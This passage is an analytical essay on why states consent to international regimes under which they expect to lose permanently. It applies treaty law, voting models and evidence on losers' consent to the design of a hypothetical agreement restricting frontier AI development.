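# Whether states accept international regimes that permanently exclude them, and how to secure their consent to AI agreements

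## What it means to accept a regime one expects to lose under

An international regime is a set of rules that states agree to follow in some field, together with the bodies that apply those rules. Every member will dislike some of a regime's decisions, but in a few regimes a state joins knowing that it will lose nearly every vote, or that other members will permanently keep something it is never allowed to have. Arms control and the United Nations system include such bargains, and negotiators now have to consider them for artificial intelligence.

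A government with no developer of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time) on its territory might be asked to sign an agreement that forbids it to build any frontier system. At present, the frontier states, which host such developers, are the United States and China. A council will interpret the ban by majority vote and can extend it, and the government's diplomats expect to win votes there only rarely. The government must decide whether signing is worth it. The states that want its signature have a harder problem, because they need to know whether it will still honor the agreement in ten years.

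A permanent loser is a state that expects to lose nearly every decision a regime makes, or that the regime bars indefinitely from something it reserves for other states. "Permanent" describes what the government expects when it signs. That expectation may turn out to be wrong, since coalitions shift and technologies get cheaper, but the government has to base its decision on it.

### Three kinds of permanent loss

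A state can lose under a regime by being outvoted. Lipscy recounts in *Renegotiating the World Order* that countries sympathetic to the Eastern Bloc frequently outvoted the United States in UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, in the early 1980s. Each country had one vote. The United States objected to paying the largest share of the budget for programmes it opposed, but UNESCO did not bar it from having any capability.

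A regime can also bar a state from having a capability. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives up the right to acquire weapons that five other states keep. It accepts this restriction by joining, not through a later vote, and it may well gain from its neighbours making the same promise.

A state can also lose by missing out on a regime's benefits. *Against Consent* (Guzman 2012), which criticizes how heavily international law relies on every state's agreement, gives the example of TRIPS, an agreement that obliged members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents and other intellectual property. TRIPS was part of the WTO's founding package when it took over the trading system in the 1990s. Developing countries had a formal say, because the WTO decides by consensus, and they remained free to invent. But developed countries produced a disproportionate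 amount of the world's intellectual property, so stronger protection primarily benefited them.

The imagined AI agreement could impose all three losses, and a remedy for one does little for the others. A state with a veto in the council would still be subject to the ban. Access to other countries' models would not give it a vote, and that access could be cut off, as foreign access to US models was in June 2026. Governments will also object to different things. A small country that never meant to train a frontier system may care only about the terms of access. A middle power, meaning a state with no frontier developer of its own but with some economic, technical or diplomatic weight, may object only to the ban itself.

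### How a state consents, and to what

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules on consent. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Usually a representative signs the text and the state later ratifies it, which establishes internationally its consent to be bound. Some treaties bind on signature alone. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that has only signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not become a party. After ratification and entry into force, the state must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so.

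A reluctant state has two kinds of relief under treaty law. The first is a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for the state that makes it. A treaty may prohibit reservations, and no state may make one incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A reservation exempting a country from a ban on building frontier AI would almost certainly fail that test, because the ban is the treaty's object. When a treaty sets up an international organisation, the organisation's competent organ must also accept each reservation unless the treaty provides otherwise. In the imagined agreement, that organ could be the council where the state lacks votes.

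The other relief is the option to leave. A withdrawal clause lets a party do so lawfully, usually after notice. If the treaty has no such clause, the United Nations convention bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and even then a party must give at least twelve months' notice. A departing state normally has to leave the whole treaty, rather than drop the ban and keep the model access that came with it.

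By default, an amendment to a multilateral treaty does not bind a party that refuses it, so a state can read all of its obligations before it ratifies. If the treaty lets a council bind members by majority vote, the state also consents to decisions that nobody has yet drafted. Suppose an AI agreement forbids training runs above a certain amount of computing power and lets the council adjust that limit. A state ratifies because its own plans fall well below the limit. Four years later a majority lowers the limit, and the state's largest planned system becomes unlawful under a rule change that the state legally consented to when it ratified.

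States seldom grant such powers. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, names two well-known cases and describes other examples as relatively rare. The two cases are the Security Council when it acts under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, and technical adjustments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. Meyer also explains that states accept standing bodies that limit their freedom because fixed membership guarantees each state a place in the next negotiation. A state can therefore make a concession now and receive one in return later, and a state that expects to decline keeps a say in later decisions.

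That explanation fits the permanent loser badly. In Meyer's example, a developing country makes concessions on intellectual property in return for a later deal on farm subsidies. It can trust the bargain because a consensus rule lets it block the subsidy agreement if the promised concession is missing. Under majority rule, the permanent loser has a seat but cannot block anything, so it needs another reason to join. Guzman points out that any member can still ignore an international organisation or leave it. This puts some limit on what a majority can impose, though a state may accept considerable losses before it does either.

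### What it costs to require everyone's agreement

Giving every state a veto might avoid the difficulty, but it has a drawback that Guzman calls the "consent problem". States judge an agreement by how it affects them, so a state will refuse one that leaves it worse off even if states as a whole would gain. In his illustration, a factory-heavy country pollutes its neighbour. Stricter controls would benefit the two countries overall, but the polluter would refuse them because it would bear the full cost while much of the benefit went to its neighbour.

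Economists distinguish Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off, from Kaldor-Hicks improvements, in which the winners gain more than the losers lose. A rule of unanimous consent allows only Pareto improvements, so it blocks many changes that would leave states better off as a group.

Suppose a limit on frontier training is worth 10 units to each of nine states but leaves a tenth 30 units worse off. The ten states together would gain 60 units, but the tenth vetoes the limit and that gain is lost. If each of the nine gives the tenth 4 units, all ten end up 6 units ahead, and the tenth has no reason to refuse. Such a transfer is called a side payment, which is money, technology, access or security given to a state in return for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse. In principle, suitable transfers can turn any Kaldor-Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement.

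In practice, bargaining gets harder as more states take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) after the Second World War. Its successor, the WTO, had 153 members when Guzman wrote, and the round of talks they had opened in 2001 had still not produced a result.

Guzman's preferred answer is to give more weight to "soft law", the non-binding rules that organisations and tribunals can issue without every state's consent. Soft law would do little for a ban on frontier AI. Meyer observes that a non-binding decision is easier to abandon because violating it has milder consequences, and a state that badly wants a frontier system would be the first to abandon it.

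### Signing, complying and staying

Accepting a regime involves three separate decisions. A government decides once whether to sign and ratify, based on everything it expects from membership. It then decides whether to comply each time it receives an unwelcome ruling. It can also reconsider its membership at any point, often after an election has brought in new leaders.

Each of these choices depends on the outside option, which is what a state would get if it did not join, or if it left. This can differ from the status quo, as it did when the WTO was founded. Developing countries had long refused stronger intellectual property rules while trading under GATT. But the WTO agreements came as a single package that included TRIPS, and the old GATT system was to end, so a country that refused TRIPS would have been outside the trading system altogether. Guzman offers two possible explanations for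 why these countries consented. One is that developed countries gave them trade concessions in return. The other is that the end of the old system left them with no better alternative, in which case there is no reason to think the deal made them better off.

The participation condition is that joining must be worth at least as much to a state as staying out. This is Guzman's point that no state consents to a net loss for itself, measured against staying out. The compliance condition is that obeying an unwelcome decision must be worth at least as much to a member as defying it. A state may meet the first condition but not the second if it finds membership worthwhile on average but one particular ruling too burdensome to obey. If it expects no punishment, it will remain a member and disobey the ruling.

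Most developing countries would have preferred not to take on the obligations in TRIPS, but they accepted them because WTO membership required it, and compliance became a major issue. Guzman concludes more generally that a state's consent to an agreement does not remove its incentive to violate it.

The United States withdrew from UNESCO after it asked for decision rules that would require support from the major financial contributors and was refused. It stayed out for nearly twenty years. Brazil had left the League of Nations in 1926 for a related reason, after the League refused it a permanent seat on the Council and offered a renewable one. Lipscy argues that the force of a threat to leave depends on the alternatives available. Development aid can come from many donors, so a dissatisfied member of an aid institution can credibly threaten to go elsewhere. In a global financial crisis there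 are few substitutes for a single large lender, so a member's complaints carry less weight. A government that can get good AI models from several suppliers will likewise bargain harder, and leave more readily, than one with a single supplier.

### Consent under pressure

Many states that accept exclusion will do so reluctantly, and some because a stronger state has pressured them. This usually does not affect whether their consent is legally valid. Pellet's *Consenting Is Not Willing* distinguishes what a state wants from what it agrees to. A government may dislike a rule, have no real choice, and still give valid consent. The International Court of Justice rejected the idea that unequal power between Iceland and its treaty partners, the United Kingdom and West Germany, could by itself void their fisheries agreements. The practical reason for this doctrine is that no state's will is entirely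 free, and if inequality were enough to void a treaty, few treaties between a large state and a small one would be safe.

The exception is duress by force. A treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter, and threats against a negotiator personally also deprive the consent of legal effect. Najandimanesh (2026) raises this rule in *Bombs for Bargains* over a treaty imposed on Iran through military coercion. On the general reading, "force" means armed force. Ding (2026) recounts in *Unequal Treaties Revisited* that nineteen states proposed adding economic and political pressure to the Vienna Convention during its drafting. They withdrew the proposal, and the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure, which Just Security notes is non-binding. A threat to raise tariffs, or to cut off chips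 or cloud computing, would therefore leave an AI agreement valid.

An agreement that a state accepts only to avoid something worse might not last. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade deal with the United States, accepting a tariff of about 19% and granting market access and policy concessions to avoid steeper rates. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had prompted the deal, and the US government imposed a uniform 10% tariff on all its trading partners, whether or not they had signed a deal. By mid-March the Malaysian trade minister was calling the agreement "null and void", according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*.

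Malaysia's exit was not final. It had signed the deal without ratifying it, and in July the same minister promised to consult members of parliament before a decision on ratification, as reported in The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In November, with new US tariffs proposed, he argued that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having been among the first to sign, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The government's support for the deal seems to have fallen when the tariff pressure lifted and risen when new tariffs were proposed. This is one bilateral trade agreement, and a court decision removed the pressure overnight, so it can't show how often coerced consent fails. But it suggests that when a state accepts an AI ban because one supplier controls its chips, its commitment is at risk as soon as a second supplier appears.

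These distinctions determine the order of a negotiator's work. The negotiator should first find out which of the three losses the state expects and how certain it is of them, then estimate its outside option, including how that option may improve after signature. The results determine what the voting rules, compensation and exit terms have to achieve, so it makes little sense to draft those terms earlier. Once the agreement is in force, the negotiator should watch for signs that consent is failing, because a member can stop complying long before it gives notice to leave.

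## Whether consent requires a real chance of winning

A common explanation in political science is that people accept losing elections because the loss is usually temporary and they may win next time. This may not apply to states. If it does, a permanent loser has little reason to obey a regime, and an AI agreement that shuts most countries out of frontier development would have weak support from the start.

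### Why election losers obey

Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), asks why parties that lose elections obey the result when some of them could fight it. His answer relies on self-interest. He knows of no evidence for some theorists' view that people feel bound by a vote in which they took part. He replaces the election with a coin toss, not necessarily a fair one, in which heads keeps the government in office and tails removes it. The winner takes the larger share of what there is to divide, the loser accepts the rest, and the winner has to toss the coin again when its term ends.

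Choosing a government by coin toss gives it no reason to behave well, because its conduct doesn't affect its chances. Both sides may still obey the toss. The loser would do better today by rebelling, but it does better over time by waiting if its chance of winning later rounds is high enough and those rounds are worth enough. The winner gives up office for a similar reason, because refusing to leave would provoke violent resistance.

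In Przeworski's notation, x is the winner's share, more than half but less than the whole, and e is the incumbent's probability of winning the next toss. A loser receives 1 − x now plus the value of all later rounds, which depends on x and e. It complies if this total is more than it expects to get from fighting.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two quantities work together. Suppose the winner takes 0.7 of each year's total, the loser gets 0.3, and a fight is worth 4 to the loser. The loser has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's. If a fair coin decides each year's winner, the loser gets 0.3 now and expects an average of 0.5 a year afterwards, which is worth 4.8, so it complies. If the incumbent always wins, the loser gets 0.3 every year, which is worth only 3, so it fights. If the rules also cap the winner's share at 0.55,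 the permanent loser gets 0.45 a year, which is worth 4.5, so it complies even though it can never win.

So even in the coin-toss argument, a large enough guaranteed share can replace a chance to win. Przeworski asks why rivals don't simply fix a division that reflects what each could win in a fight, instead of tossing a coin. He answers that no contract can cover every future situation, so somebody has to decide the matters it leaves open. If one side always decides them, it can use that power to weaken its rival until the stronger side no longer needs to honour the original division. Taking turns in office prevents this.

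Suppose an AI agreement guarantees excluded states access to frontier models, but a council on which they are always outvoted decides what counts as access. The guarantee then gives them only as much access as the council's majority chooses, which is a serious difficulty for permanent exclusion.

Losers' beliefs about their chances of winning later also matter, not only the true odds. Good Authority, a political science publication, explains that in Przeworski's account, losers stay within the rules because the rules are predictable while the results are uncertain. If one party tries to overturn an election, its opponent may conclude that it would never win again under that party and so have less reason to obey the rules itself.

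Przeworski's evidence on how long democracies last partly fits the argument. Democracies fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. Income mattered far more. A democracy with an income per head under $1,000 could be expected to last about eight years, while none with an income above $6,055 had ever fallen. This may be because losers in a rich country have more to lose if democracy breaks down, whatever their chances at the next election.

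### What changes among states

A party that defies an election result risks facing a police force and an army that obey the new government, whereas a state that defies a council faces only what the other members decide to do about it. Przeworski adds that the losers of an election can infer that they would probably lose a fight too, because the larger side would probably win where people are roughly equally armed. States that lose a vote can't infer this when each state has one vote. Forty small countries can outvote the United States, but no one thinks they could force it to obey.

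Defiance is also safer for a defeated state than for a defeated political party. The party has to rebel, at great risk, or put up with the result, while the state can leave the regime or stay and quietly ignore the decision. The future benefits of membership therefore have to outweigh what the state would gain by defying the decision.

Political parties take turns in power because voters change their minds and parties change their programmes. States' positions change less easily, because a country's interest in a limit on AI training depends on whether it has developers, chips and cheap electricity, which it can't gain by campaigning. A state that loses on training limits can still win sometimes if the regime handles many different questions, since it might be in the majority on incident reporting. Regimes among states therefore have to rely on this variety of issues, instead of alternation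 in power, to give losing states a chance of winning.

### A model of voting without enforcement

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) analyses an organization of this kind. The organization considers one proposal per period, which gives every member a benefit B only if all members carry it out. Carrying it out costs a member either a low amount, θL, or a high amount, θH. B lies between the two, so a member gains from the proposal if its cost is low and loses if its cost is high. Before the vote, each member knows only its own cost.

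In the two-member illustration, the benefit B is 1 and a member's cost is either 0.5 (θL) or 1.2 (θH). If the members disagree and the proposal is adopted, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, a net gain of 0.3. Over many such proposals, both members do best by adopting everything that either wants, though each must sometimes act against its own interest. With more members, the efficient rule is to adopt a proposal whenever the supporters' total gain exceeds the opponents' total loss. For N members, this requires at least N(θH − B)/(θH − θL) votes, rounded up, which is usually some form of majority.

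Nobody can force an outvoted member to act. If it refuses, it saves itself a loss of θH − B. The others respond by ending cooperation for good, so it also forfeits whatever future decisions would have brought it. It complies if

θH − B ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · U(q)

where δ is the discount factor and U(q) is a member's average gain per period when q votes are enough to adopt a proposal. The fraction δ/(1 − δ) adds up all future periods at their discounted value. At δ = 0.9 it equals 9. This puts the compliance condition into algebra.

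Ending all cooperation is a drastic threat, and members would be tempted to resume cooperating afterwards. Maggi and Morelli suggest that threatening to expel the offender would be more believable. Expulsion harms the offender just as much and the other members much less.

In the model, the best rule that members will obey is either the efficient majority or unanimity, never anything between. Suppose an organization has ten members and an efficient majority of six, and outvoted members keep defying decisions. Raising the requirement to eight votes would make defiance more attractive. A member that loses under the new rule gains exactly as much from defiance as before, but the organization now passes fewer worthwhile proposals, so the future benefits it would forfeit are smaller. The problem disappears only at ten votes, because then no member ever has to act against its will.

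When a smaller group can act alone and keep the benefits to itself, the alternative to majority rule is a coalition of the willing, in which only the states that voted for a measure take part. An agreement to share safety research could work this way, but a ban on frontier training could do so only while the states outside it are unable to train frontier systems.

Majority rule survives only if future cooperation is valuable, which depends on δ and U. δ is higher when governments are stable and the organization makes decisions often, and U is higher when members tend to agree. In the model, like-minded states find majority rule easier to sustain because each has more to lose from a breakdown, even though unanimity would be little burden to them.

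The condition is harder to meet on high-stakes issues, because a member gains more by defying a decision that hurts it badly, while the value of future cooperation stays the same. For middling values of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity on sensitive matters and majority rule on technical ones. Maggi and Morelli point to the European Union, which decides most questions by majority but requires unanimity on foreign policy and on admitting new members. In an AI agreement, a majority could probably settle the format of incident reports, but members would be much more tempted to defy a majority decision to tighten a training limit.

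Payments from the majority to the minority reduce what an outvoted member saves by defying the decision, so majority rule survives at somewhat lower values of δ. But a member that cares little about the future will also refuse to pay its share. Payments can also tempt a state that favours a proposal to vote against it in order to collect compensation.

Maggi and Morelli give only an "initial intuition" about states that are powerful outside the organization. Such a state loses less if cooperation ends, so the threat of ending it restrains the state less, and the state may need a veto. Macé and Treibich (2021) study unequal groups formally in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*. If only efficiency mattered, each group would get votes in proportion to its stakes. But when cooperation is voluntary, the groups with the least incentive to cooperate need extra weight,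 and some may need a veto. A summary for general readers by AMSE, the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, adds that states that would respect the agreement anyway get only the ordinary share. Many permanent losers would therefore get no extra votes, because those go to states that could credibly walk away, and a poor country that depends on the regime could not.

### When a state knows which side it will be on

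All of Maggi and Morelli's main results depend on the assumption that, when members choose their voting rule, none of them knows which side of future issues it will be on, and a member's vote on one issue doesn't help predict its vote on the next. Economists call this a veil of ignorance. The assumption fails by definition for permanent losers, and Maggi and Morelli accept that it fails wherever present differences between states predict future ones. They consider it reasonable where future issues are hard to foresee.

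The following small numerical example extends the model by dropping the assumption, and is not a result from the original paper. Three states vote on one proposal per period, which passes with two votes. B is 1, and the cost is 0.5 for a supporter and 1.4 for an opponent, so a supporter gains 0.5 and an opponent loses 0.4.

To begin with, every state favours half of all proposals, independently of the others. All three agree to a proposal in one period out of eight, and each gains 0.5. In three periods out of eight, two states outvote the third, and the average gain is 0.2. In the other half of all periods the proposal fails and nobody gains or loses anything. This gives

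U = (1/8 × 0.5) + (3/8 × 0.2) = 0.1375

Unanimity would yield only 0.0625. An outvoted state saves 0.4 by defying the vote, so majority rule holds if 0.4 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × 0.1375, which means δ must be at least about 0.74.

Whether a government complies can depend on how often the council votes. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 complies if the council votes every year. If the council votes only every four years, the discount factor from one vote to the next is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the same government defies it. Compliance can also depend on the stakes. With a discount factor of 0.8, the future is worth 0.55 to each state, which is enough to make a state accept an ordinary loss of 0.4, but not an exceptional proposal under which it would lose 0.9.

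If the third state instead favours only 10% of proposals, it gets a measure it wants in 7.5% of periods, and the others adopt one it opposes in 22.5%. Its average result is (0.075 × 0.5) − (0.225 × 0.4) = −0.0525. Because it now expects to lose from the regime's future, no discount factor is high enough to make it comply. It also wouldn't join if it lost nothing by staying out. The change barely affects the other two states, which each still average 0.1275 a period, so a majority can be content with a regime that one member is about to abandon.

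When the third state favours about 21% of proposals, membership is worth as much to it as staying out. It might sign at that point, but it would defy the first decision that went against it. At δ = 0.9, it must favour about 30% of proposals before it will obey such decisions.

Finally, suppose the third state never favours any proposal. The other two outvote it whenever they agree, which is a quarter of the time, so its payoff averages −0.1 a period. If they give it a side payment of s every period, which it loses permanently if it defies a decision, it complies at δ = 0.9 when 0.4 ≤ 9 × (s − 0.1), so s must be at least about 0.144. The other two together gain 0.25 a period from the measures they adopt, so they can make the payment and still gain. Under unanimity they would get nothing, because the third state would block every proposal.

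Whether the third state has a vote matters less than whether it likes the decisions. The table compares several versions of this state. In each, the other two states still favour half of all proposals. When the third state has no vote, a proposal passes only if both of the others support it.

| The third state's position | Its average gain per period | Lowest δ at which it complies |
|---|---|---|
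| Votes, favours 50% of proposals | 0.1375 | 0.74 |
| Votes, favours 30% | 0.0425 | 0.90 |
| Votes, favours 10% | −0.0525 | none |
| Has no vote, favours 90% | 0.1025 | 0.80 |
| Has no vote, favours 50% | 0.0125 | 0.97 |
| Votes, favours nothing, receives 0.144 | 0.044 | 0.90 |

A state that has no vote but usually agrees with the decisions is a far safer member than a full voter that nearly always loses. A voteless state that favours half of the proposals is less reliable. It joins because it gains slightly from membership, but it complies only if it is extremely patient. Maggi and Morelli find the same pattern when one member decides everything. The other members may still gain on average and join, but they gain less than under an equal rule and have a stronger reason to defect.

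Most United Nations members have no vote on the Security Council at any given time, yet its resolutions bind them. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett 2020) extends the model to unequal states and explains that they comply because they value remaining in the organization enough to accept an unfavourable decision today. This result is partly built into the model, which assumes that even a state with no say gains on average from the organization's actions. The paper also finds that unequal states have options besides the efficient rule and unanimity, and can often do better with voting weights that vary from one decision to the next or with partial measures. A state with a better outside option is harder to attract and to keep compliant.

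A real chance of winning is therefore only one source of future value. A state without one may still get that value because it shares the regime's aims and rarely minds the result, or because the majority pays it. But the calculation assumes that the payments will continue. Przeworski's warning about the side that always decides applies here, because a majority that no longer needs the loser's cooperation can stop paying. A payment of 0.144 that the state expects to receive only half the time is worth 0.072, which is too little even to make membership worthwhile. A chance of winning votes has the same weakness if the majority can change the voting rules, but a state with enough votes to block such a change can protect itself.

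### Evidence on repeated losing

Researchers who study "losers' consent" ask how people react to political defeat. Earlier election studies found that voters who had lost twice were less satisfied with democracy than those who had lost once. But those studies compare different kinds of voters, and years pass between elections. Kern, Marien and Muradova addressed this in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* (2024) by assigning losses at random.

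In January and February 2019, 2,146 people in Ireland voted in three mock referendums on the waiting period for divorce, the voting age and a constitutional article about women's life within the home. After each vote, the researchers told participants whether the majority had agreed with them. These results were made up, and chance alone determined who lost and how often.

People who lost the first vote were 1.79 points less willing, on a seven-point scale, to accept and comply with the decision than people who won it. Among those who lost the third vote, people who had lost more often before were less willing to accept and comply. Average ratings of the fairness of the process fell from 5.82 out of 7 with no losses to 5.62 after one, 5.31 after two and 5.09 after three.

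Opinions of the political system as a whole were more stable, and one or two losses did not change them significantly. Compared with no losses, three losses lowered satisfaction with democracy by only 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and political trust by only 0.70 points on a scale from 0 to 40. The people who lost three times were also the only ones who never won, so the experiment can't show whether the declines came from the third loss or from never winning, which is the possibility that matters more for a permanent loser.

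These findings apply only partly to governments. Kern and colleagues note that the effects could be too small because participants had nothing at stake, or too large because their defeats came minutes apart. A foreign ministry also has reasons to comply that a survey participant lacks, such as other deals with the same states. The experiment does suggest how a government's own citizens might react to a long run of defeats abroad. If they come to believe that a council is rigged, opposition parties will use that belief against the government, and each act of compliance will do it more political damage at home.

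A survey of elites comes closer to the people who make these decisions. Tallberg and Verhaegen, in *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers* (2020), analysed interviews with 722 people in leading positions in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. About half worked in politics or government, and the rest in fields such as business, the media and research. The interviewees rated their confidence in eight institutions. If elites judged an institution by their state's voice in it, their confidence should have been highest where their state had the most formal power.

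Elites' confidence in an institution only partly matched their country's formal power in it. In the United States, which has a veto on the Security Council, 55% of elites had confidence in the Council. The share was the same in Germany and slightly higher in Brazil, although neither has a permanent seat. Confidence was 73% in Russia, which also has a veto, and 33% in South Africa, which does not. Formal power matched confidence moderately well for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and poorly for the G20 and the WTO.

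Tallberg and Verhaegen then compared individuals, using questions about the IMF, the Security Council and the UN climate convention. After accounting for other attitudes, they found that people who thought an institution was fair and effective had significantly more confidence in it, while those who thought their state had more influence did not have significantly more confidence in any of the three. Each additional point of satisfaction with the IMF's fairness nearly doubled the odds that a person had confidence in the IMF. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, based on a survey of 860 elites from the same years, likewise found that satisfaction with democracy, effectiveness and fairness was most consistently linked to legitimacy beliefs. The two samples probably overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

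The survey weakens but doesn't refute the claim that a state must have influence before its elites will respect an institution. The estimates for influence were positive for all three institutions but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and people who trust an institution will tend to call it fair as well. Confidence in an institution also differs from compliance with it. The United States left UNESCO and Brazil left the League of Nations in disputes over how much say they had. States with alternatives to an institution may care more about having a say than the survey suggests, or may use it as a bargaining demand. Tallberg and Verhaegen lean towards the second view.

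### Interest and fairness

On the account so far, a permanent loser obeys if the regime is worth enough to it. Another tradition holds that permanent losing is wrong in itself. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano and others have discussed persistent minorities, groups that have equal votes but lose nearly every time. The objection is that such a procedure no longer treats them as equals, so they have less obligation to obey it. Kern and colleagues quote the legal scholar Lani Guinier making a similar point, that rules "perfectly fair in form" can in practice exclude particular groups from meaningful participation.

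This argument is mainly about whether the loser ought to obey, and a government could accept it in full and still comply because it needs the money. The argument can also be used to predict how states will behave. If states care only about their interests, a large enough payment will secure their consent, whether or not the excluded state has a seat. If they also care about fairness, some will refuse terms that would leave them better off, and an offer of money may look like an attempt to buy their equal standing.

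The Irish experiment gives the fairness explanation some support, because participants' acceptance fell with each defeat even though they had no material interest in the results. Kern and colleagues suspect that defeat frustrates people, who then blame the procedure, but they treat this as exploratory because their design could not establish the mechanism. The elite survey also supports the fairness explanation over one based on influence. Respondents' views of an institution's fairness had little to do with how much influence they thought their own state had. An excluded state might therefore come to regard a regime as fair without gaining any votes, for instance because the same limits bind the powerful members or because the council gives reasons for its decisions. Neither study included a government that had to choose between a profitable agreement and an equal one.

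Treating unfairness as an extra loss from obeying combines the two explanations. In the three-state example, the state that never wins loses 0.4 each time it carries out a decision it opposes. If public anger at home adds 0.1 to this loss, the payment that keeps the state compliant at δ = 0.9 rises from 0.144 to about 0.18 a period. If the added loss reaches about 0.29, the payment uses up the whole 0.25 that the other two states gain, so they no longer benefit from offering it.

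A negotiator can find out roughly how much a reluctant government objects to exclusion itself by offering it two versions of the agreement, one with more compensation and one with less but a real part in drafting the rules. A government that takes the money is mostly worried about its interests. If the government chooses the second version, or rejects both while admitting it would profit from either, a larger payment is unlikely to win its consent.

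## Working out what a state would get by staying outside

How much negotiators must offer a reluctant government depends on what that government would have if it refused. The three-state examples set that value at zero to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real negotiation, negotiators have to estimate it, and they can easily compare membership with the wrong alternative.

### Two ways of being outside

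If a government refuses to join, the regime may fail, leaving the government with roughly what it has today. Or the other states may go ahead, and the government then has to live with a regime it doesn't belong to.

A state outside a regime has no duties under it, but can still be much worse off than if the regime did not exist. *Abiding by the Vote* (Schneider and Slantchev, 2013) gives two examples involving the United States. The United States stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, but its exports fell because the countries that ratified the treaty tightened their import rules. It also stayed out of the International Criminal Court, then worked hard to get other governments to promise not to surrender American soldiers to the court.

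A negotiator can estimate the value of staying outside by taking what the state has today, subtracting what it would lose as an outsider, and adding any benefits it would get from the regime without joining. The losses might include export markets, technology, and any say over rules that its companies will have to follow anyway.

Suppose that having no regime is worth 10 to a state, membership is worth 7, and exclusion from a working regime is worth 4. Membership is a loss of 3 compared with no regime, but a gain of 3 compared with exclusion. The right comparison depends on p, the probability that the state's refusal stops the regime. Staying out is then worth

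10p + 4(1 − p)

and the state should join if this is no more than 7, which means that p is at most 0.5. One state's refusal seldom stops the others, so p is usually close to zero and exclusion is usually the right comparison. The exceptions are states that the regime can't work without, and states whose ratification the treaty requires before it takes effect.

Free benefits can reverse the result. If a group of states cuts pollution, an outsider breathes cleaner air without cutting its own, and exclusion might be worth 12 to it instead of 4. The state will then stay out unless the members pay it to join or penalise it for refusing. A limit on dangerous AI systems is partly like this, because it would protect outsiders too. A negotiator therefore has to check that exclusion would hurt a state before relying on its fear of being excluded.

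### When strong states can go ahead alone

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) is about regimes whose founders don't need every other state to join. In a review, Cafruny (2001) writes that Gruber disputes an assumption common to the main theories of international relations, that cooperation benefits every state that signs.

Gruber argues that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they gain from a regime even if nobody else joins. Once they create it, no state can return to the earlier situation. Other states have to choose between joining and exclusion, and some will join even though they were better off before the regime existed. In the example above, such a state drops from 10 to 7 because refusing would leave it with 4.

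The founders don't have to threaten anyone for this to work, and they may not even want the other states to join. The pressure is more believable than an ordinary threat because the founders would be carrying out a plan that benefits them anyway.

One of Gruber's cases is Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. The United States and Canada had signed a free trade agreement in 1988. In Gruber's account, Mexico would have preferred that neither agreement exist, but the 1988 agreement threatened to divert trade and investment from Mexico to Canada.

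Mexican and American archives give this account some support. *Echoes of 1992* (Long 2014) reports that the Mexican government's development plan of April 1989 opposed regional trading blocs. By July 1990, President Carlos Salinas was saying privately that the world was moving towards blocs and that Mexico would have to join one or be passed by.

The main objection is that Salinas wanted the agreement for its own sake. He telephoned President Bush on 8 March 1990 to propose the talks. His government had been opening up the economy, and a treaty with the United States would make those reforms harder for a later president to undo. Brookings' *No Turning Back* (2016) traces Mexico's request to the US–Canada agreement, as Gruber does, but also describes a government so keen to lock in its reforms that it gave up developing-country status in the negotiations. If Salinas valued locking in the reforms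 enough, he would have preferred NAFTA even to a world without blocs, and the case would not fit Gruber's theory.

The timing also fits Gruber's argument poorly. In October 1989, well after the US–Canada agreement, Mexico's trade minister still ruled out a free trade agreement with the United States in the short or medium term, because the two economies were at such different levels of development. By then Mexico had courted Japan, whose prime minister visited in September 1989 without making specific new pledges. Salinas toured Europe in early 1990 and found its governments preoccupied with the former communist countries. German chancellor Helmut Kohl told him that Mexico would attract investors only as part of a large bloc. During that trip, Salinas decided to approach Washington.

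Salinas later gave both motives. Mexico had opened its market unilaterally and wanted something in return, he wrote, and "commercial blocs were forming and we could not remain on the sidelines." The archives therefore support the claim that a government may enter a regime it rejected only months earlier once its alternatives get worse. This is weaker than Gruber's claim, because the archives don't establish that Mexico lost compared with its original position. Long adds that trade quadrupled and foreign direct investment quintupled over the next two decades, while wages and productivity disappointed. None of this settles what Salinas expected in 1990.

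Negotiators could apply Gruber's distinction by asking whether a government would cancel the regime for everyone if it could. If it would, it is joining only because exclusion is worse. The answer may also change with the government, because one president may value a treaty for binding successors and a later one may resent it.

### Closing off the alternative

Strong states can also deliberately remove an alternative. The draft United Nations Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto any substantive decision. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which completed the Charter, many smaller states wanted to weaken this veto. Australia proposed an amendment to remove it from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes but keep it for the use of force and other enforcement measures.

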